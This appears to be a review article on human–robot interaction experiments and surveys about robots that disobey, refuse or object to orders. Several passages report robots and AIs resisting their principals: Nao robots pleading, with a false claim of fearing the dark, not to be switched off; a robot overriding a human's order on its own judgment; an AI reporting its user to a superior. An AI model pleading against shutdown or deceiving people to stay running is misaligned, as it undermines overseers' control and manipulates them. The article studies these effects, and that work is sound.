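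Participants approved slightly more of disobedience when the doctor was an AI, and most when a robot nurse disobeyed an AI doctor. Approval in that case was 0.66 points higher than for the other three kinds of disobedience (95% CI 0.18 to 1.15). The penalty for a robot that used force remained even when a human doctor had given the order.

Each person saw only one version, so nobody compared an obedient robot with a disobedient one. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that people might answer differently if asked directly which they wanted.

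### What care home residents said

An anthropologist on the team also read the story to 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine Finnish care homes. They heard only the version in which a robot uses force. Most reacted with aversion or fear, and many were so preoccupied with the loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. Residents who still managed most of their daily lives felt more threatened than some who needed a great deal of care.

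The interviewer then asked how they would feel if the nurse were human. Some thought that would be worse because a human would know what they were doing. Many others said a human nurse could at least explain the decision or show empathy. A 73-year-old woman said a human nurse could ask the doctor what the order meant. A 91-year-old woman worried about the robot because "I don't know if the doctor has actually ordered it or something."

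These residents feared a robot that obeys, and complained that they could neither argue with it nor trace its order back to a person. A robot that refused to use force would have spared them in this story, but they still could not have questioned it, and it might later have refused them something.

### A surgeon told to stop

A Polish review, *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots* (Wasielewska, 2021), repeats the Finnish result rather than independently supporting it. Wasielewska states in the abstract that decisions to remove someone's autonomy are less acceptable from robots than from humans. That finding comes from a 2019 draft of the nursing-robot paper, which she discusses alongside a small study of her own.

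Her own study had 40 students, 28 of them women, with an average age of 21. In one story, a robot surgeon is performing a heart operation when the head of the hospital orders it to stop so that a young human surgeon can take over. The robot knows that it could finish faster and better, but it obeys. The students rated how right it was to obey, and the analysis scored their answers from 0 to 5. The average was 3.55 for the robot and 3.25 for a human surgeon in the same position, but the difference was not significant.

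Students who approved mostly said that a robot should obey its supervisor, or that the head of the hospital must have had a good reason. Some stressed that they had assumed no one's life was at risk. The patient on the operating table expresses no wish about who should operate, while the patient in the nursing story has clearly said no. That may explain why obedience seemed acceptable in the surgery story but not in the nursing story. However, Wasielewska did not include a version in which the surgeon refuses, and the students might have approved of refusal too.

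In another story, a military robot abandons its mission to avoid damage and capture. The students rated this decision 3.18 for the robot and 3.83 for a human soldier, a significant difference (p = 0.014). The robot at Tufts counted possible harm to itself as a reason to refuse. The students apparently gave that reason less weight for a robot than for a person, although some defended the robot by saying that the enemy might reprogram it as a spy.

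The students in Wasielewska's study always read the robot stories before the human ones. In an earlier study about a runaway train, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people judged the action's permissibility differently for robots and humans only when the human story came first. Wasielewska's fixed order may therefore have hidden some differences in how the students judged robots and humans.

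### Missile strikes and unethical orders

Malle and colleagues later studied a case involving a military command. The three surveys in *AI in the Sky* (2019) described an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound, risking a child's life, or cancel the strike.

According to Laakasuo and colleagues, participants blamed a human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and they blamed a machine less than a human for disobeying the order. This gap between human and machine shrank when the story freed both from their superiors' orders. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a machine as less bound by the chain of command than a human pilot, for whom cancelling the strike is a violation in itself.

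In both the hospital and the military stories, people judge a machine more leniently relative to a human when each disobeys than when each obeys. But participants in the military studies assigned blame, and people who blame a machine less for refusing may not want it to refuse. They might blame a drone little because they think it cannot be responsible for anything. The care home residents reasoned this way when they insisted that the robot itself was not responsible.

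In a 2007 online survey funded by the US Army Research Office, Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology asked whether a military robot may refuse an unethical order from a human. They reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* that, of 430 people, 59% agreed, 25% disagreed and the rest were neutral or had no opinion. More people chose "strongly disagree" (16%) than "disagree" (9%).

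About two thirds of the general public accepted refusal, compared with 60% of people with military experience, 56% of robotics researchers and 49% of people with policymaking experience. The last figure is imprecise because only 69 respondents had made policy. Policymakers were less willing than the other groups to let robots refuse, even though they were the most willing to accept autonomous robots in military roles.

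Moshkina and Arkin infer that people consider ethical behaviour by a robot more important than human control. The question gives limited support for this because it stipulates that the order is unethical, but they summarise it as an order that the robot "finds unethical". A person could easily accept refusal when an order really is unethical but reject it when the robot's opinion is the only evidence. Other survey results also give some reason for caution. Averaged across military roles, 85% of respondents accepted the use of a human soldier, 73% a robot under a soldier's control and 51% an autonomous robot.

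More than half the respondents were robotics researchers. The survey reached the public largely through internet discussion groups and articles in magazines such as *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel*, and people had to request a link to take part. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledge that this produced a self-selected group of interested people. They treat most of their results as descriptive and use statistical tests only for the robotics researchers.

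### When the refusal serves a superior

In the nursing story, refusal protects the person in the room from a superior's order. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) describes reactions to roughly the reverse case, in which an AI rejects the instructions of the person it is dealing with and passes information to a superior, in what looks like a military hierarchy.

The most common complaint, made by fourteen participants, was that the AI had acted without permission. Eleven described insubordination or other resistance to the person's wishes. One said the AI "goes a little alpha and moves into an action state", and others spoke of it taking control. Some found the scenario unrealistic because the chatbots they knew agreed with everything and never acted on their own.

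The comparison with the nursing experiments is loose because this study was small, concerned an AI rather than specifically a robot, and focused on bad behaviour, which may have encouraged people to look for faults. Still, it suggests that approval of disobedience depends partly on whose side the machine takes. The nurse lets the patient have their way, while this AI reports the user to a higher authority. Several viewers of the Sam and Riley videos had asked about that kind of reporting.

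### What people raise unprompted, and what national surveys measure

All of these researchers presented the conflict to their participants. A survey without a story can help show whether people think of refusal unprompted. Nomura, in *General Republics' Opinions on Robot Ethics*, asked 400 people in early 2013 what they imagined on hearing "robots" and "ethics" together, what ethical problems robots might cause, and how to solve them. A survey company recruited 100 people in each of Japan, the United States, Germany and France.

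About 60% answered the first question with a realistic concern or a vaguer apprehension, 13% mentioned science fiction, and the rest had no concrete problem in mind. When asked what problems might follow, 22.5% named unemployment, with national figures ranging from 13% in Japan to 36% in France. Only 9% mentioned crime or war. Nearly half named something else, such as accidents or the blurring of the line between robots and humans.

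Refusal and obedience had no category of their own. Some answers about them may have been counted among the other problems, so the survey doesn't show that nobody thought of them. It does suggest they were less prominent than jobs, which had a separate category. Two coders independently coded 40% of the answers and agreed well enough to make the counts fairly trustworthy. However, a sample of 100 per country is small, and Nomura cautions against generalising from it.

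The proposed solutions are more relevant to who controls a robot. Across the four countries, 42% wanted to restrict what robots can do or where people use them, with the most support in Japan (52%) and the least in France (30%). One respondent wrote that people should not give robots the ability to "think". That would rule out a robot that weighs its orders, but people gave such answers about robots in general, without having heard an example of a robot refusing anything.

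No nationally representative survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover whether a robot should obey, when it may refuse, or who should be able to override it. The questions about robots in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which draws on responses from about 1,230 Americans, measure general unease. On a scale from 1 (not at all concerned) to 7 (extremely concerned), respondents averaged 4.42 for robots becoming sentient and 4.00 for robots caring for the elderly, compared with 5.34 for AI influencing elections.

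Responses to the question about elderly care varied widely, with 17% not at all concerned and 18% extremely concerned. But an extremely concerned respondent might be picturing either a robot that refuses to bring Emma her drink or one that holds a patient down on a doctor's orders.

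## Experiments that vary how and why the robot refuses

Researchers have used experiments to test how a refusal changes people's opinion of a robot, which polls about whether robots should obey can't show. Some compare a refusing robot with an obedient one, and others change only the wording of the refusal. Most use short stories or videos and ask people to rate the robot straight afterwards.

### The pallet and the emergency exit

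Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, wrote a story about two warehouse robots, ALPHA-25 and BRAVO-11. A worker tests them remotely by giving both the same commands. They behave identically until the worker tells them to put a pallet in a spot that turns out to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot says "Okay" and blocks the exit. The other apologises and says that it "would be violating safety regulations by blocking an emergency exit".

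Gordon Briggs, who helped write the 2015 program at Tufts, now works with Wasylyshyn at the US Naval Research Laboratory. They recruited 60 unpaid volunteers through email lists at two other Navy centres and analysed the answers of the 55 who passed at least three of four attention checks. About three quarters were men, and the average age was 42. Each person rated both robots on three established trust questionnaires and a single question about trustworthiness. One of the questionnaires has separate scores for performance and morality.

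| Measure | Scale | Robot that obeyed | Robot that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on the robot | 1 to 7 | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| Trust in its performance | 0 to 5 | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morality | 0 to 5 | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| How often trust-related descriptions fit it | 11 steps | 8.63 | 9.63 |
| "Trustworthy" (single question) | 0 to 5 | 2.84 | 3.75 |

The refusing robot scored higher on every measure, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. But participants did not rate the robots before the command about the exit, so the study cannot show whether refusing raised trust in one robot or obeying lowered trust in the other. The reliance scores suggest that obeying lowered trust, because the refusing robot scored only slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4, while the obedient robot scored well below it.

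The obedient robot also said less than the refusing one. On the 11-step questionnaire, the refusing robot scored furthest ahead on "provides appropriate information" (4.16 points) and "provides feedback" (2.69 points). Participants may have rated the refusing robot higher for its warning about the exit as much as for its refusal. A third robot that warned the worker and then blocked the exit anyway would have helped separate the effect of the warning from that of the refusal.

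Participants rated the obedient robot higher for following directions and for performing exactly as instructed. Briggs and Wasylyshyn also report that people found the refusing robot less predictable, as in an earlier study of theirs. The gap in the newer study was 0.76 points, with a standard deviation of 3.94, which could easily be due to chance in a group this size. Although participants trusted the refusing robot more, they wanted a good way to monitor its decisions about as much as they did for the obedient robot.

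The refusing robot makes no mistakes in the story. Briggs and Wasylyshyn suspect that unwarranted refusals or overlooked hazards could make people trust it less than a robot that always obeys, and they had begun collecting data on this. They have also looked at what a robot might add to its reason for refusing. The full title of *Beyond Justification* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2026) proposes that "constructive elaborations" may make a refusing robot seem more trustworthy.

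### When the user cannot see the reason

Unlike readers of the warehouse story, who know about the exit, a user in the middle of a job may know only that the robot is not coming. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied this situation with 38 people, who played a computer game lasting about 20 minutes. The player searches a burning building with a robot teammate and needs its help to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the player calls the robot and it declines because it is helping someone else out of the building, which the player cannot see. Half the players got the message "I'm busy", and the other half were told that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot came back after 30 seconds in both versions.

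The game asked players nine times how much they trusted the robot, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Message | Just before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Players' trust in the robot initially fell by more than three points after it refused, even when it gave a reason that most people would accept. By the end, players who had heard the reason trusted the robot about as much as before, while the others had recovered only about half of the trust they lost (p = 0.026 for the difference between the groups).

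A longer questionnaire, completed before and after the game, gives weaker evidence that explanations help. Average trust fell by 6.35 points among players who heard "I'm busy" and by 5.79 among those who heard the reason. Webb and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the explanation helped, because only the first drop was statistically significant. But the two drops are almost the same size, so they do not show that the reason made a difference.

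The robot in the game postponed its help but did not object to the command. It refused on goal priority, which should be among the less contentious of the five checks as grounds for refusal. Trust still fell sharply, probably because the player needed the robot at that moment and had no other evidence for the reason it gave. "I'm busy" is also curt, so the experiment cannot separate the value of the information from that of ordinary politeness.

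### Matching the tone to the offence

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) kept the robot's disapproval constant and varied how harshly it spoke. They recruited 60 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed answers from 58. In their videos, a Pepper robot teaches two students the board game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money.

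The robot replies with a question or a rebuke. For the wallet request, the question is "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" and the rebuke is "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" The rebuke is the greater face threat because it openly criticises the student. Participants saw all four combinations of request and reply. They rated the robot's harshness from 0 (not harsh enough) to 100 (too harsh), with 50 as ideal, and answered five questions about its likeability. They had also rated its likeability before any refusal.

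| Request | Reply | Harshness | Liking compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | Close to ideal | No clear change |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh | Lower |
| Wallet | Question | Probably not harsh enough | No clear change |
| Wallet | Rebuke | Close to ideal | No clear change |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the face threat of a refusal should be proportional to the seriousness of the offence. They have much stronger evidence against harsh replies to minor offences than against mild replies to serious ones. The Bayes factor was about 89,000 for the rebuke being too harsh for the hint, and 96 for the accompanying drop in liking. It was only 2.65, below the usual threshold of 3, for the question being too mild for the wallet. Since the mild reply did not make people like the robot less, even in the wallet case, the researchers advise designers to err on the gentle side.

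That advice seems to conflict with the later ratings of Sam and Riley's robot, in which indirect replies did worse than direct ones, but the measures differ. People may like a robot that hints at its disapproval and still doubt that the hint will work.

The study has no robot that simply looks in the wallet or gives the hint, so it can't show whether people like a robot less when it refuses than when it obeys. The question, like the evasive reply to Riley, leaves open whether the robot will help.

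### The gender of the robot and of the person it refuses

Jackson and colleagues' first study used a Pepper, a robot with a narrow waist and a skirt-like base. In *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) asked whether gender had affected the results. They repeated the Battleship videos with a Nao, whose body is less clearly gendered. Some viewers saw "Bob", with a male voice and blue subtitles, and others saw "Alice", with a female voice and pink subtitles. The student who made the request was a man for some viewers and a woman for others. The researchers analysed ratings from 118 Americans, 54 women and 64 men.

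The results for tone were similar but clearer. Viewers again found the rebuke too harsh for the hint, and this time they also found the question not harsh enough for the wallet (both p < 0.001). Neither matched pair differed significantly from the ideal.

The results for gender were more complicated:

- Men tended to like the male robot more after it gave a rebuke and the female robot less after it gave the same rebuke.
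- Women tended to prefer a robot that refused a person of the robot's own gender.
- Both men and women tended to find a robot of their own gender less harsh.
- Viewers found the robot too polite when it refused a man.

Jackson and colleagues expected people to dislike a robot that refused a man, but found roughly the opposite. They suggest that people see men as more responsible for their actions and women as more deserving of protection, and that a female robot that refuses breaks an expectation that women will be nice.

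These patterns are tentative. There were eight combinations of viewer, robot and student gender, with about 15 people in each. For the first three patterns in the list, the researchers found no significant differences when they followed up by comparing particular pairs of groups. They also tested many combinations of factors on four ratings, which usually produces a few apparent effects by chance.

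If the patterns are real, they create a problem for designers who rely on ratings to choose a robot's tone. The male and female robots used the same words about the same wallet. A company that adjusted each robot until viewers were satisfied would make the female one meeker and build its customers' prejudice into the product.

### Why proportion is hard to compute

"Make the harshness match the offence" sounds like a rule that a program could follow. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, wrote a deliberately naive formula for it in order to show what it leaves out. The formula scores each possible reply by adding its moral benefit, which comes from correcting people's beliefs about the offence, to its social cost, which comes from embarrassing the offender. In simplified notation:

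score = Σ ( |s − bᵢ| − |s − c| ) − Σ ( wᵢ × f )

Here, s is the actual severity of the offence, bᵢ is how severe listener i thinks it is, and c is how severe the reply makes it sound. The weight wᵢ is how much the offender cares about looking good in front of that listener, and f is the face threat of the reply. Both sums cover everyone who hears the reply, including the offender. A longer version adds a penalty for misstating the severity, which could be larger for a robot teacher than for a robot tour guide.

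An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Suppose the wallet request has a severity of 8 out of 10, but the student who makes it thinks it is only a 3. A rebuke conveys the full 8 and has a face threat of 4. A mild question conveys a 4 and has a face threat of 1. If the student is alone with the robot and has a weight of 1, the rebuke scores (5 − 0) − 4 = 1 and the question scores (5 − 4) − 1 = 0, so the robot should give the rebuke.

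Now suppose a teacher is in the room who already knows how serious the request is, and whose opinion matters three times as much to the student. The teacher's presence adds (0 − 0) − 12 = −12 to the rebuke and (0 − 4) − 3 = −7 to the question, bringing their totals to −11 and −7. The robot should say nothing, because silence changes no beliefs, embarrasses nobody and scores zero. If it does speak, the mild question is now better than the rebuke.

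The example also exposes a flaw in the moral part of the formula. The listeners' prior beliefs add the same amount to every reply's score, so they never affect which reply is best. The robot would therefore speak the same way to a student who didn't know the request was wrong as to one who did.

Wen and Williams list further difficulties. Embarrassment probably grows more slowly as the audience gets larger, since ten extra listeners matter more to someone who has two than to someone who has 102. Bystanders who have done the same thing without knowing the norm may feel accused too. Victims may welcome the rebuke, or resent the robot for speaking for them and making them look unable to defend themselves.

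The formula also counts all embarrassment as a cost. Some embarrassment might be useful, because a harsh reply can make a stronger impression and comfort the victim. Wen and Williams mention the Confucian idea that shame helps people improve themselves. But if designers gave this benefit too much weight, the robot might look for chances to shame people in public.

The hardest quantity to supply is s, the actual severity, which must be known before the formula can be used. Wen and Williams acknowledge that it is an open question where a robot's norms should come from. One of their suggestions is to ask particular communities which norms they follow. The Battleship studies show how difficult that could be even for a small matter. In unpublished pilot tests, viewers' opinions on whether the robot may give the hint were spread roughly evenly from impermissible to permissible. Averaging those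 answers would produce a number for the program, but not a norm that the viewers shared. Wen and Williams also warn against "norm policing", in which robots that call out bad behaviour become tools of surveillance or state oppression.

### Which reason the robot should give

A robot may have more than one reason to refuse. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) imagine a woman who tells a robot to bring her a colleague's backpack so she can try to guess his laptop password. If the robot says only that its arms are too weak, it implies that a stronger robot would help. If it says only that the act would be wrong, she may conclude that it could lift the backpack. Giving both reasons takes longer and may make the moral one sound less important.

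They tested these options on 97 Americans recruited through Prolific. In the videos, a person tells a Nao to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabbie, who is asleep. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants learned beforehand that pushing is somewhat challenging for the robot and that throwing is nearly impossible. Each person saw three of the nine requests and, for each one, chose the best of four replies. This gave 291 choices:

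| Reply | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and I would probably or certainly fail | 126 |
| "I cannot do that", with no reason | 20 |
| I would probably or certainly fail | 13 |

In the two replies that mention failure, the robot cited only a 10 percent chance of failure for the easiest action, which is a poor reason to refuse. But this does not explain why people disliked the reply that mentioned only failure, because they chose it just as rarely when the chance was 100 percent.

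In 258 of the 291 choices, or 89%, people wanted the robot to say that the act was wrong. One participant wrote that the robot's ability to throw "should not be the decisive factor". Those who wanted both reasons often said they would learn more about the robot's limits, or the person would stop asking. One thought that hearing the robot's full reasoning "ensures better oversight".

Hanson and colleagues conclude that robots should always give the moral reason and add the practical one selectively. Their data support always giving the moral reason but do not show when to add the practical one, because neither the difficulty of the action nor the seriousness of the offence affected people's choices.

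People may also judge a robot differently depending on whether it appeals to a value, which researchers call a justification, or just describes a cause, which they call an explanation. In the warehouse, "there is an exit behind that spot" would explain the refusal, while "people must be able to get out in a fire" would justify it.

Bertram Malle and Elizabeth Phillips compared justifications with explanations in 2023, using dilemmas in which the robot might violate a norm whether it acted or not. According to Hanson and colleagues, justifications preserved trust and reduced blame, while accurate explanations of the cause did not. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* appears to be a later account of the same research, so it is probably not independent confirmation. It covers three experiments with 3,596 participants, far more than any other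 study here. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. Those people seemed to blame the robot for the particular act but still consider it capable of making trustworthy decisions in general.

### A well-delivered refusal and the right to refuse

A person can judge the delivery of a refusal, such as how polite and well reasoned it is, separately from the robot's standing, meaning whether it is entitled to refuse at all. Emma, the patient in the care robot poll, might appreciate a gentle reminder of her doctor's advice and still insist on deciding what she drinks. Riley's colleagues might find the robot insufferable but still want it to keep their paycodes safe.

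The experiments mostly measure how people react to the way a robot refuses, not whether they think it is entitled to refuse. Participants in the study with Gabbie chose among four refusals, so they could not say that the robot should obey. In the Battleship videos, a rating of "too harsh" could mean that the robot chose the wrong words or that it should have given the hint. The warehouse study comes closest to testing whether people think a robot is entitled to refuse, because it includes an obedient robot. But the robot that refuses relies on a safety regulation that presumably binds the worker too, so a worker could accept that refusal without accepting that a manufacturer may write its own rules.

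The stories also favour refusal because most of the commands are plainly wrong. Few people would defend blocking an emergency exit, searching someone's wallet or pouring hot coffee on a sleeping woman. Even the three requests that involved an empty cup averaged 4.73 out of 7 for wrongness. A human passer-by could refuse all of these without any special authority, so approval of the robot's refusal is weak evidence of what authority people would give it in a disputed case. The exception is the request for a hint, the only command here on which people were known to disagree widely. It is also the only one for which the 2019 study found that people clearly liked the robot less, when it refused with a rebuke.

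The findings on justifications apply more broadly because they include people who disagreed with the robot. But if a good justification can restore trust among people who disagree, it can do so whether or not the robot was right. A manufacturer could use the same technique to make workers more comfortable with a rule they have good reason to oppose.

One experiment suggests that explanations do not always have this effect. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) used questionnaires and interviews to measure trust in conflicts between people and robots. People trusted the robot more when they had more control during a conflict, but the robot's explanations made no significant difference. The players in the firefighting game had no control over whether the robot came, yet they recovered more trust when they heard a reason. However, their robot returned after half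 a minute, and a user whose robot never returned might care less about the reason and more about being able to overrule the robot.

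## Laboratory studies of people facing a robot that objects

A robot that objects to an order may gain influence over the person who gave it. People's ratings of a robot are a poor measure of this influence, because people do not always obey the machines they like. Sidney Scott-Sharoni ran four experiments at Georgia Tech in which people rated humanlike AI agents more highly but were more likely to obey the robotic-sounding ones. A better test is to have a robot protest and record what the person does.

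In 2014, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz published a study in which participants ordered a small robot to knock down towers, including one it had built. The robot obeyed some participants but protested to others when they came to the tower it had built. Participants who faced the protest were more likely to leave that tower standing.

Knocking down the tower would have hurt nobody, unlike blocking an emergency exit, but some people still gave way when the robot objected. This supports the worry about influence better than the warehouse study does, since no safety rule backed the robot's objection. But these people also lost very little by giving way, and someone who needed the tower gone might have insisted.

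Researchers later looked for the source of the effect. In one experiment, the robot's appearance did not seem to matter. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, then considered whether people had been responding to the robot's voice rather than its objection. They concluded that a protest in words can be useful even if the robot does not say it aloud. If so, designers could not remove a robot's influence just by taking away its face or voice, because a message on a screen might have some of the same effect.

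### Asking not to be switched off

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, let 85 people choose whether to switch off a robot they had just interacted with. The robot had behaved either socially, imitating a human, or functionally, like a machine. It then either objected to being switched off or said nothing, so there were four groups of about 21 people. Participants who heard the objection were more likely to leave the robot on, and about a third of them did so.

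The experimenter had told participants, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." They could therefore leave it on without disobeying anyone, so the robot's objection only had to influence a choice they were free to make.

People hesitated longest when the robot objected after behaving like a machine. Horstmann and colleagues had not expected this result, and it does not fit the idea that a robot has to befriend people before it can influence them. Perhaps the plea surprised participants because the robot had shown no sign of feelings, and they needed time to make sense of it.

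*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes an experiment at the University of Debrecen in Hungary in which a robot's plea contradicted a direct human instruction. The researchers told 106 students, aged 21 on average, to switch off a Nao robot at the end of a task. When a student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." An experimenter behind a partition controlled the robot from a laptop.

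The task was to find a path across a board of tiles. Őrsi and colleagues varied who guided whom because they expected people to give way more readily to an equal than to a subordinate.

| Relationship during the task | Participants | Left the robot on |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: the person and the robot guided each other | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Superior: only the person guided the robot | 35 | 10 (29%) |
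| Conversation only: neither guided the other | 33 | 12 (36%) |

Overall, 33% left the robot on, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.777). The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

The students' position did seem to affect how long they took to decide. Those in the superior position decided faster when they switched the robot off and more slowly when they left it on. Őrsi and colleagues infer that being in charge makes it easier to see the robot as just a robot. That would be mildly reassuring for users, who normally give the orders. However, only ten people in the superior group left the robot on, and the experimenter timed everyone by hand with a phone. The average decision took 19.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 23.4, so one or two very slow people could have shifted a group's result.

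The 33% figure also overstates how many people sided with the robot, because it includes students who turned to the experimenter and said they did not know what to do. The experimenter assured hesitant students that switching the robot off was safe and would not harm it. According to the paper, everyone then switched it off, so the robot's objection seems only to have delayed them.

Őrsi and colleagues describe an older experiment that fits this pattern. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues asked people to switch off a robot after playing a game with it, and told them that this would erase its memories and personality. Everyone switched it off, but they hesitated almost three times as long if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable during the game.

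The Debrecen study had no group with a silent robot, so it can't show how many students would have hesitated without the plea. The experimenter had also told the students not to leave the robot alone under any circumstances, which may have suggested that it needed looking after. In interviews afterwards, six students said they had worried about their own lack of skill, with comments such as "I was afraid of ruining it." A laboratory visitor might check with the experimenter out of politeness or concern for expensive equipment, without pitying the robot.

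Őrsi and colleagues also report that students who felt more tension were more likely to leave the robot on. But the students rated their tension after making the decision, and one item on the questionnaire, "I was very unsure whether I should turn NAO off", comes close to describing the hesitation that tension is supposed to explain. The evidence that negative attitudes towards robots make people less susceptible to the plea is also weak. A direct comparison showed no significant difference in attitudes between those who switched the robot off and those who did not (p = 0.388). The effect appeared only when the researchers reduced a larger statistical model that had not fit the data.

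Novelty probably increased the hesitation. None of the students had met a humanoid robot before, and about half expressed surprise in the interviews. The robot also spoke English, a foreign language for them, so some may have needed a moment to be sure of what they had heard. A single encounter can't show whether an owner who heard the same plea every night would be more likely to soon ignore it or to grow attached to the robot and find the plea harder to refuse.

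In both switch-off studies, the robot objected, but the person could still switch it off. The Debrecen robot also gave a false reason, since a Nao is not afraid of the dark. Unlike the warehouse robot's warning about the exit, a false plea can influence people without telling them anything useful, and a manufacturer could write one to keep its product in use. The stakes were low, however, because leaving the robot on for a few more minutes harmed nobody. People may be harder to sway when giving in would mean losing time or money.

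### A robot that wants the lift

Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, studied a conflict in which the person had something to lose. Each of the 335 participants watched an animated delivery robot at a lift too small for them both, with time running short. A text had led them to expect either a submissive or an assertive robot. The robot asked politely for priority or demanded it, and either entered first or waited for the next ride.

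Participants were less accepting of the robot if it gave a command or entered first. Babel and colleagues attribute this to the common expectation that robots will be polite and submissive. Most participants accepted the robot and let it go first when it asked politely, but only if the text had prepared them for an assertive robot.

The study took place online and measured what people intended to do. Participants did not have to wait in a lobby with heavy shopping, so the results may overstate how often people would really give way. The robot also put its own delivery ahead of the other person's trip rather than objecting to an order, so the study is arguably a better test of whether people let a robot claim priority than of whether they accept a refusal.

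In earlier studies that Babel and colleagues review, people gave way to robots less often than to other humans. They were less willing to help a robot when they had a competing task, even if the robot's task was more urgent. Some demands provoked reactance, which is resentment at a threat to one's freedom to choose.

Babel and colleagues suggest that the public may need to learn to see some robots as equals, for instance when a hospital robot is carrying urgent medicine. The argument is reasonable in that case, but it would also suit any company that wanted its robots to get through buildings faster. A person waiting for the lift may have no way to tell the two situations apart.

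### When the robot has authority

Other researchers have put the robot in charge. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes an experiment in which 46% of participants obeyed a Nao robot that told them to do things they did not want to do, while 86% obeyed a human in a lab coat. The researchers noted that people may assume a robot is malfunctioning when it asks for something unusual. They also thought that people may attribute the robot's authority to a person. Someone who obeys a robot in a laboratory may therefore be obeying whoever set it up, much as the Debrecen students looked to the experimenter.

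*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews research on whether giving a robot more authority makes people comply, and describes the results as mixed. In one experiment, people were more likely to comply with a robot they thought had more authority than the experimenter. In another, by Jois and Wagner, people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot.

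Saunderson and Nejat (2021) tested how a robot's rank affects its influence by having a robot suggest answers in memory and attention tasks. Participants changed their answers more often for a robot presented as a peer than for one presented as an authority. In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson says people must see an authority as legitimate before they will follow it.

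In *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in three experiments with 431 people, having published their research plans in advance. Power here meant control over resources. The leader, a human or a robot, had the final say on a decision and divided the bonus. In the first two experiments, the researchers varied whether the leader seemed competent and whether it had gained its position by a fair procedure. People complied more with a robot when its power seemed legitimate.

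In the third experiment, people judged the leader's legitimacy for themselves. They saw the robot leader as less legitimate than the human one and complied with it less, and the difference in perceived legitimacy statistically accounted for the difference in compliance.

In these online tasks, people decided how to allocate resources under uncertainty. The robot was usually virtual, and it led instead of objecting, so the results may not carry over to a subordinate robot that questions an order. But they suggest that a robot's influence at work would depend partly on how the employer introduces it. Workers might listen more to a robot if their employer presents it as competent and fairly appointed, which would give the employer a reason to present it that way whether or not it was true.

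### When the robot only asks which one

A robot designed to keep its opinions to itself, so that its objections don't influence people, may still not be neutral. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) studied clarification requests, the questions a robot asks when an order is ambiguous. If someone tells a robot to punch Sean and it asks which Sean, it gives the impression that it is willing to punch at least one of them, even if it goes on to refuse.

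In an online experiment, 58 Americans first watched a video in which a Pepper robot says that a colleague's experiment has been running on a laboratory computer all night. They then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). In a second video, a person gave Pepper an order involving a computer, and Pepper asked whether the person meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Half the participants saw an order to inspect the computer, and the other half saw an order to knock it over. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

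Before the second video, participants' own ratings averaged about 2. Afterwards, those who had heard the order to knock over the computer gave higher ratings on both questions. The difference from the control group was about one standard deviation, which is large, and the Bayes factors were 331 for the robot's supposed view and 310 for the participants' own. Two earlier experiments with written dialogues produced similar results.

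The evidence that something changed people's judgement is strong, but the robot's question may not have been the cause. The two groups heard different orders as well as different questions. A person who casually tells a robot to knock over a computer may give the impression that the computer doesn't matter, whatever the robot replies. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the order itself, or hearing about the idea repeatedly, could explain the result. To isolate the question's effect, they would have needed groups that heard the same improper order followed by silence or a refusal.

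Participants may also have changed their minds about the facts rather than about right and wrong. Someone who decides that the computer must already be broken can still believe it's wrong to destroy working equipment. Participants answered straight after the second video, which lasted about ten seconds, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasts. It also doesn't show whether the change would affect what people do, because it recorded only their opinions and not their behaviour, as the switch-off studies did.

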